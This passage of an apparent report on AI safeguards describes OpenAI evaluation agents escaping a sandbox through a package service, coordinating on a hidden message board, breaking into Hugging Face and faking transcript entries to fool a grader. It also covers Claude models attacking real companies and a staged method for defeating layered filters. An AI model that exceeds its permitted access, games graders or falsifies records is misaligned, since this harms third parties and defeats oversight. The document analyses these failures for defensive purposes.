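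By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help find a flaw that let them send internet requests through Artifactory. On 26 June, during an ExploitGym run, agents exploited another flaw to become administrators of the service. Staff saw signs of trouble several times.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that should have been impossible | The warning didn't lead to a wider response |
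| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and then evidence that someone had administrator control of Artifactory | They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | They stopped ExploitGym and traced the Hugging Face attack to it the next day |

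Responders on 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages, but a week later the leaders handling the outage still did not know about the board or its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

Rebuilding Artifactory erased the board, and OpenAI closed the flaw that had let agents become administrators. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. Later that day they started a new board by writing messages in folder names. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to go online directly. OpenAI's network rules blocked the connection, so the agent connected through Artifactory instead.

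On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, and by that afternoon they were running commands on its systems. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud, database and messaging systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

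METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of starting the test, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without attacking the assigned programs. But they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained a flag, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how flags were obtained, so the ones they already had would have passed.

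OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, since nobody can measure a model's skill at attacking if a filter blocks its attacks. But OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, didn't run on these evaluations either, so nothing judged the agents' actions while they did the work most likely to turn dangerous. The sandbox was the only safeguard left, and it failed in both of the ways that containment can fail. Agents misused a route that the rules permitted, as in the leaks from Copilot and Claude Cowork, and they found flaws in the software behind it.

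### Whether the production guardrails would have caught it

OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The claim covers several safeguards, and OpenAI tested all of them after the incident.

| Safeguard | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers around the model | Scored answers to ExploitGym tasks | Would have flagged the high-risk answers |
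| Product instructions, and the software that runs the model | A new test of how often models break into infrastructure during ExploitGym | The rate can fall more than 100-fold |
| Auto-review, a model that checks risky actions before they run | Read records of some of the runs involved | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each |
| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Applied in retrospect | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

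The classifier result is the least informative. ExploitGym asks a model to attack software, so a classifier that looks for attacks would flag even an agent that stayed in its sandbox. The classifier might well have prevented the intrusion, but only by blocking the test itself. METR wasn't asked to assess this, but it thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

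The hundredfold drop comes from instructions to stay within bounds and from the surrounding software, not from a filter. The instructions change what a model tends to do, much as written rules did in Siren. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. OpenAI also credits the result to ChatGPT's software in one passage of its report and to the software of Codex, its coding agent, in another. If the same reduction applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. They might never have built up a message board, but even one agent with a working method could still do damage.

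Auto-review is a filter on actions, like Anthropic's auto mode, and OpenAI tried it on the real attack. A filter that stops most attempts still misses some, and those misses matter more when there are many agents. Suppose 700 agents each try one decisive step and the filter misses 1% of attempts. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%, and an agent that succeeds can post its method for the rest. But the filter would also have stopped about 693 attempts, each of which could have raised an alarm. A filter like this therefore works poorly as a barrier against a large group of agents but very well as a detector, provided that somebody responds to the alarms.

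As in other replays, the recorded agent can't try something else after a block. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless work. METR's experience is another reason for caution, because when GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts for the investigators, it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

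The reasoning monitor's result applies to the version OpenAI had deployed by late August, when it already knew from the incident what to look for. OpenAI also used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitoring methods in its review, and it doesn't say how well a monitor from early July would have done. A day's notice helps only if staff act on it, and they had weeks in the real incident.

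These tests do support using filters alongside a sandbox, because a separate program can still read an agent's commands even if Artifactory has a flaw. They make it likely that filters would have helped OpenAI discover the attack sooner, but they are much weaker evidence that filters would have stopped it.

A monitor also needs accurate records. METR found that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all in small tests, while trying to deceive the grader. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though the two accounts may refer to different records.

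### Filters that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face's investigators ran into filters that OpenAI's agents had not faced. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the investigators sent leading commercial models a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack to analyse. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The investigators didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

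The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company then finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also meant that the stolen credentials in the log didn't leave the company.

The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, much as Anthropic's can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner. METR had the same problem. OpenAI's classifiers interfered with its analysis until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers.

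In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, objects that no leading provider offers incident responders a verified way around the filters. OpenAI did have a trusted-access programme for security work, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. A team trying to expel an intruder can't wait for an application to go through, so vetting has to happen beforehand.

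Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The experience does suggest, however, that those measures have drawbacks. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as defenders can, so filters on hosted models deny attackers only whatever ability those models have beyond GLM-5.2's. The filters can still be worthwhile if that extra ability is large.

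### Anthropic's open door

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during six runs, the earliest in April. As at OpenAI, the models ran without their usual classifiers and monitoring.

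Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment, and Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment did have internet access, so no model had to escape to reach the internet.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

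In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python code. Early in its reasoning, it noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure.

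In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after determining that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warns that three isolated cases can't establish a trend.

Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, though it doesn't describe a test. This is plausible, but the safeguards would have blocked the exercise as well. The same objection applies to OpenAI's claim about classifiers.

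The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open.

### Bad isolation, or the limits of isolation

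In *The AI escape is a red herring*, Whiteley (2026) argues that the OpenAI incident was an ordinary security failure. Whiteley blames the sandbox instead of the AI, and sees the real problem as people's inability to tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

There are good reasons to blame the intrusion on faulty isolation. OpenAI connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service, Artifactory, gave many of them the same login and let the service go online. Agents couldn't have used the service to get out if it had been offline and held only packages that staff had downloaded in advance. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been publicly known for weeks. On 19 July agents used a public flaw of this kind to take over the underlying machine, and went on to gain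 administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation even better, because the isolation there was missing.

But even careful engineers can fix only the flaws they know about, and the agents also exploited several that nobody had reported. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the tester concluded such a machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking.

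Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also raises a problem that better containment doesn't solve. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions, which changed what the recipients did. He argues that if agents did the same through email, Slack or shared documents instead of the package service, this could support a worm, an attack that spreads by getting each agent it takes over to pass it to the next.

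The records show that this influence was strong. METR examined 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code. Some agents refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data.

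CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. A sandbox controls access, so limiting what the agent does with that access requires another control. OpenAI's agents were allowed to reach Artifactory so that they could install packages, but the same access also let them leave messages.

The two sides are partly talking about different systems. An agent taking a hacking test doesn't need to hear from other agents, so its operators can give it a private package store and cut every other connection. But an office assistant has to read messages from strangers, some of whom will be using agents, and blocking those messages would stop it from doing its job. An attack through those messages is prompt injection with another agent as the attacker, and the same defences apply.

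Blocking every route to the outside has proved difficult, even for research agents. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent contacted an outside chatbot through the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. This route resembles Lampson's covert channels.

### Tighter limits and more monitoring

Both companies responded by tightening the limits on what agents can reach and by monitoring what they do. These are the basic measures in AI control, and neither depends on knowing why the agents misbehaved. The agents weren't trying to harm OpenAI as such, but a system built for a hostile model would also have had to handle an overeager one.

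OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. Given the Trail of Bits result, the second set matters because an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine should still be unable to reach the internet. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

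Monitors now read the reasoning and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in training or evaluation. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the run went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to the people who respond to alerts.

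Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape that environment, and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Both companies had switched their filters off because a filter against hacking makes a hacking test impossible. The new classifier solves much of this problem, because it blocks attempts to leave the sandbox but still lets the agent attack its assigned target.

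Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to block internet access by default, check the block before every evaluation, and confirm that each task can be solved. Before a test begins, the model should try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and report any way out it finds.

The extra security slowed both companies' work. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and some of its training, and at the end of August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

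The monitoring also has weaknesses. It relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on that reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide how it actually reasons. Anthropic's reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct alerts about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

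## What the cases share, and the evidence for combining

OpenAI and Anthropic were each relying mainly on one boundary when their agents reached external systems, and both have since added more layers. How much an extra layer helps depends on how the existing ones fail. The table sets out the seven cases.

| Case | Who causes the harm | Text or action | What was filtered | What was contained | What failed | Cost to usefulness |
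|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing a superintelligence | The AI | Persuasive text, then action once released | Messages, by a human gatekeeper | Network access, or the number of bits per answer | The gatekeeper, in three of five games | The safest designs only choose from a list |
| Constitutional Classifiers | The user | Text | Questions and answers | Nothing, apart from vetting for the unfiltered version | A few attackers got through after long effort | 0.05% of traffic refused, with more trouble for biologists and security staff |
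| The proof about prompt filters | The user, helped by an altered model | Text | Prompts and answers | Nothing | Every filter much faster than the model | Not measured |
| Twelve defences, and EchoLeak | Mostly an outsider | Mostly action | Text the agent read | In EchoLeak, the addresses of images | Most defences under adaptive attack; in EchoLeak, a permitted Teams service | With the strictest filters, 39% of tasks completed instead of 74% |
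| CaMeL | An outsider | Action | Nothing | Tool calls and the data in them | False information, and small leaks | 54% of tasks completed instead of 83% |
| Claude Code and Cowork | The user, an outsider or the agent | Action | Proposed actions | Files and network access | Testers approved 86% of dangerous commands; data left through Anthropic's servers | Set-up work, and less visibility for security teams |
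| OpenAI's agents | The agents | Action | Nothing during the test | Internet access | A shared package service | Slower research afterwards |

Persistent attackers eventually beat most of the filters, as in the last two days of Anthropic's public demonstration. Harmful requests that looked legitimate got through without persistence, as when an employee pasted in a colleague's prompt and Claude Code sent off the credentials. The resemblance between harmful and legitimate requests also causes false positives. Filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators because their requests resembled an attacker's.

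Three of the boundaries failed through a route someone had opened on purpose. Copilot could load images through Teams, Cowork could reach Anthropic's servers, and OpenAI's agents could install packages. Each service also did something its users didn't need. The other common cause was a flaw in the boundary itself, as in Claude Code's start-up settings and OpenAI's package service. A boundary can do very little when the harm consists of information. It can't make a weapon recipe in a chat window safe, and CaMeL can't verify that a bill it has been asked to pay is genuine.

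These weaknesses differ, which is a good reason to use both. A patient attacker who gets past the filter still can't send data to an address the boundary forbids, and a filter might detect stolen files leaving through a permitted one. But among the deployed products in the table, only Copilot and Anthropic's agents ran filters and boundaries together, and EchoLeak got past both in Copilot.

### The arithmetic of layers

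A filter that misses 5% of attacks lets at least one of 100 independent attempts through with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

Now add a second layer that, tested alone, misses 10% of attacks. The usual argument for layers multiplies the two rates, which gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the idea with safeguards that each fail 10% of the time and together fail 1% of the time. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats the general case, in which the chance that both layers miss the same attack is

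p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.065, or about 2.5%, five times the 0.5% rate for independent misses.

| Defence | Misses per attempt | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| First layer alone | 5% | 99.4% |
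| Both layers, independent | 0.5% | 39% |
| Both layers, correlation 0.3 | 2.5% | 92% |
| Both layers, the second missing everything the first misses | 5% | 99.4% |

In the third row, the second layer still stops 90% of attacks in general, but only about half of those that get past the first. Stopping half helps on each attempt, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* stresses that correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer without removing it. But little of that benefit remains over 100 attempts. Even with two independent layers, an attacker who tries 100 times gets through 39% of the time, so limiting the number of attempts also matters.

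More layers don't help against attacks that fool all of them for the same reason. Say 1% of attacks do so, and each layer independently misses 10% of the rest. Two layers then miss about 2% of attacks, five miss about 1%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 1%. *SAGE* (2026) proves a limit of this kind and concludes that developers have to reduce the shared weakness, for example by using layers from different vendors with different training data.

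False positives accumulate too. If two independent layers each block 1% of harmless requests and either one can stop a request, together they block 1.99%. Ten such layers would block nearly 10%.

### Whether layers fail independently

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested whether several teams writing the same program separately would make different mistakes, as software engineers had hoped. They found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and also found that the versions' failures overlapped substantially.

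Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the same thing for checks on agents' actions. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules, each looking for a pattern in the action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed separately | Predicted to miss together | Actually missed together |
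|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers, ln P / ln g, where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rules and the judge were equivalent to 2.06 layers. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same company.

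Testing each layer alone can therefore mislead a developer about what to add. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

The rules aren't full containment, because they block forbidden patterns and let everything else through. On a set of cases mostly outside the rules' intended subjects, they missed 52.9%. Yang warns that nobody was adapting to the checks, and that someone familiar with the rules could word an action to avoid every pattern. The result supports pairing a model's judgment with fixed rules, but doesn't establish how well the pair would withstand attack. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says a key unanswered question is whether the protections around agents fail independently enough for layering to provide real assurance.

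### Attacking one layer at a time

Like correlation, feedback about which layer blocked an attempt can remove the benefit of multiplying miss rates. Suppose two independent layers miss 5% and 10% of attempts. If an attacker has to defeat both with the same attempt, the joint miss rate is 0.5% and success takes 200 attempts on average. If the attacker can instead see which layer blocked each attempt, defeat the layers in turn and combine the results, the average is 1/0.05 + 1/0.10 = 30. The work adds up instead of multiplying, much as a combination lock is easy to open if each wheel clicks at the right digit.

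In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a real pipeline with one filter on the questions to a 14-billion-parameter chat model and another on its answers. On a set of unambiguously harmful requests, the strongest ready-made attack they tried never succeeded, but a staged attack that targeted each component in turn succeeded on 71%. An attack developed on a substitute pipeline succeeded on 33%. The researchers had chosen the best candidates for that attack by checking them against parts of the target, so the figure somewhat overstates what an attacker without that access would achieve.

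The conditions otherwise favoured the defence, because the researchers had set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate. But the filters were small and publicly available, so the 71% is weak evidence of the success rate against a stronger commercial system. McKenzie and colleagues do report finding vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by working on one component at a time.

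They recommend hiding which layer blocked a request. All refusals should look the same, and a request should pass through every layer even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer did. Developers should also avoid releasing their filters or closely related ones. EchoLeak followed a similar pattern without any automated search. Its wording got past the classifier, its link format avoided the link removal, and its use of Teams got around the allowlist.

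### Gandalf the Red

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of layered defences, a game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. The security company Lakera, which runs the game, randomly assigned players in this study to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of assistant. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, it collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 people. A player succeeded only by entering the right password, so no model had to judge whether an attack had worked.

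The researchers compared three strategies. The first was to narrow the assistant's job. Against GPT-4o-mini, players solved an average of 1.50 levels when the assistant was a general chatbot, 1.12 when it discussed only certain topics and 1.01 when it only summarised text. Both kinds of restriction also reduced the average on the other two models. However, the restriction was only an instruction in the model's prompt. It changed what the model tended to do without removing any access, so the experiment doesn't measure containment.

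The second strategy was layering. Three levels each used a different main defence: a check for forbidden strings, a second model that looked for malicious behaviour, or a long set of instructions. The final level combined all three. Everyone who reached it had already beaten each defence separately, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% of them won, depending on the kind of assistant. Some of the others may have lost interest, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop. When the researchers resubmitted players' last prompts to all three defences, only 14.5% were blocked by every one, which suggests the defences caught different attacks.

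These players had plenty of practice on the separate layers, but most probably lacked a systematic way to combine their partial successes into one prompt. STACK's attackers had one, which explains the apparent conflict between the two results.

The third strategy was to end a session after a set number of blocked prompts. With all the defences combined and a limit of three, this stopped 75% of the attacks that no single defence had caught. Most players had set off a defence several times before they found a prompt that worked. If a filter misses 5% of attacks, an attacker has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only a 14% chance if the third block ends the session and they can't start another. This is a modest combination of filtering and containment, because a fixed rule removes access based on what the filter has blocked. It works less well against someone with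 many accounts.

All of this makes the model less useful to honest users. Those with awkward questions also reach the limit, and the longer instructions shortened the model's answers even when it didn't refuse anything. Pfister and colleagues tested harmless use on artificial sessions made from single prompts, so their estimates of this loss are rough. Guarding one password is also much simpler than guarding an agent that handles email.

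### A filter, a boundary and both on the same attacks

Few studies have compared a filter, a boundary and the two together on the same tasks. The closest is *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), by Cheng and Tsao, who work at a laboratory of the security company Trend Micro. They tested an email assistant based on GPT-5-mini. They took 22,899 different attacks from a public competition, each meant to make the assistant send an unauthorised email, and kept the 649 that worked on the undefended assistant.

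Their boundary splits the assistant into two agents. One reads the emails but isn't allowed to send any, and the other can send emails but sees only the first agent's summary. Their other measure makes the assistant put its summary into fixed fields, such as sender and subject, which removes much of the persuasive wording.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| None | 649 (100%) |
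| Fixed fields only | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents only | 2 (0.31%) |
| Both | 0 |

The boundary provided nearly all the protection. The drop from two successful attacks to none is only weak evidence for combining, because a combination no better than the two agents alone would still have about a 13% chance of stopping all 649 attacks.

The comparison is also an imperfect match for filtering and containment. Putting content into fixed fields rewrites it instead of judging it. The researchers did build a check for suspicious summaries, but they let everything through to measure what it would have caught. Nobody adapted the attacks to the new design, but an attacker who studied the format could try to build on the traces of the injection that reached the summary in 63.7% of cases with both measures on. The task was only to summarise emails, which an assistant with no permission to send email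 could have done safely. The experiment doesn't measure how well the design does a job that requires sending email.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, combined four controls in a system of six cooperating agents. As containment, each agent signed its messages and had only the tools its role required. A classifier cleaned content passing between agents, and a monitor looked for unusual messages. Together the controls reduced successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. The effects reported for the separate controls mostly concern different kinds of attack, so we can't tell from them how much the combination added to the best single control. The attacks that still got through mainly had structures that the classifier or its accompanying format check didn't recognise. The controls added 225 milliseconds, or about 5%, to a job that took 4.8 seconds.

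Sometimes one layer accounts for almost all of a combination's strength. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested a set of defences that included ordinary code checking each answer for a secret. The full set leaked nothing in 5,000 attacks. Without the code check, 23 attacks got something out, though none revealed very much. The check also leaked nothing when it ran alone, so the other layers would have mattered only if it had failed.

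The companies' own tests leave the same gap. Anthropic's three combined mitigations nearly eliminated misuse in Siren, but none of them was containment. OpenAI tested its guardrails on recordings or in separate experiments instead of running them together against live agents.

### Filtering the training data

Some developers remove dangerous material from a model's training text, a method that has features of both filtering and containment. Software reads documents and rejects some of them for what they contain, as a filter does. But the method is meant to limit what the model can do, which makes it like containment. After training, there is no classifier left to deceive, and rephrasing a question won't supply knowledge the model never acquired. However, nothing outside the model enforces the limit, as a sandbox would, and anyone who can retrain the model can try to put the knowledge back.

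The method matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Users can delete a classifier that comes with the model, and they control any sandbox it runs in.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep them from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with harmless questions on neighbouring subjects. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A more selective version, used in the last stage of training, ran those documents through a classifier and removed only the ones it flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. On questions where the model couldn't guess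 from a list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities weren't noticeably worse.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected text. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't weaken them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous material.

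Filtering gave no such protection when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. An agent with a search tool could find such a passage. That resembles a leak through a permitted route, except that the dangerous information comes in instead of going out. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could also read the passage, so the model may add little.

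Adding circuit breaking helped here by keeping the models from using the passage. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attack that exploited the weaknesses of both defences by fine-tuning the model and then supplying the passage.

A company that doesn't release its model's weights could make use of the weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. The company would then control access with an ordinary permission instead of judging each question.

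Data filtering works better against some kinds of harm than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds it more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

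### Later work on training data

Removing whole documents is wasteful, because a mostly harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

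A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject was filtered from its training data. After the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. Models trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Whether filtering and refusal training help each other therefore depends on details of the filter.

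*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) is much less encouraging about how long the protection lasts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The filtered models became worse at predictions about viruses but stayed about as good at other predictions. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability, and the computing time cost only about $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

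That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that the text would be the expensive part, noting that the collection and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. The two positions are compatible, since data filtering is weak protection where the missing material is easy to download and stronger where assembling it would take expert help.

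Suppressing a filtered subject during training makes it harder to recover than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals to train the model to predict medical text less well. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make the model match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was about 20-fold at this size but only threefold in their smallest model. The suppression still takes little training to undo, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model.

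All these methods depend on finding the dangerous material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that found 98% of it, but only 44% of what the filter removed was harmful. The paper discusses an alternative called knowledge localisation, in which developers train the model to store knowledge of a dangerous subject in particular parameters and then delete those parameters. Experiments suggest that this can work even when developers have identified only half of the harmful examples, because related material tends to end up in the same parameters.

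Maiwald and colleagues point out that localisation could also give a company two versions of a model from one training run. Trusted users would get the complete model, and everyone else the one without the dangerous parameters. Jailbreaking the second version would expose much less than jailbreaking Claude Fable does, at least until someone put the knowledge back.
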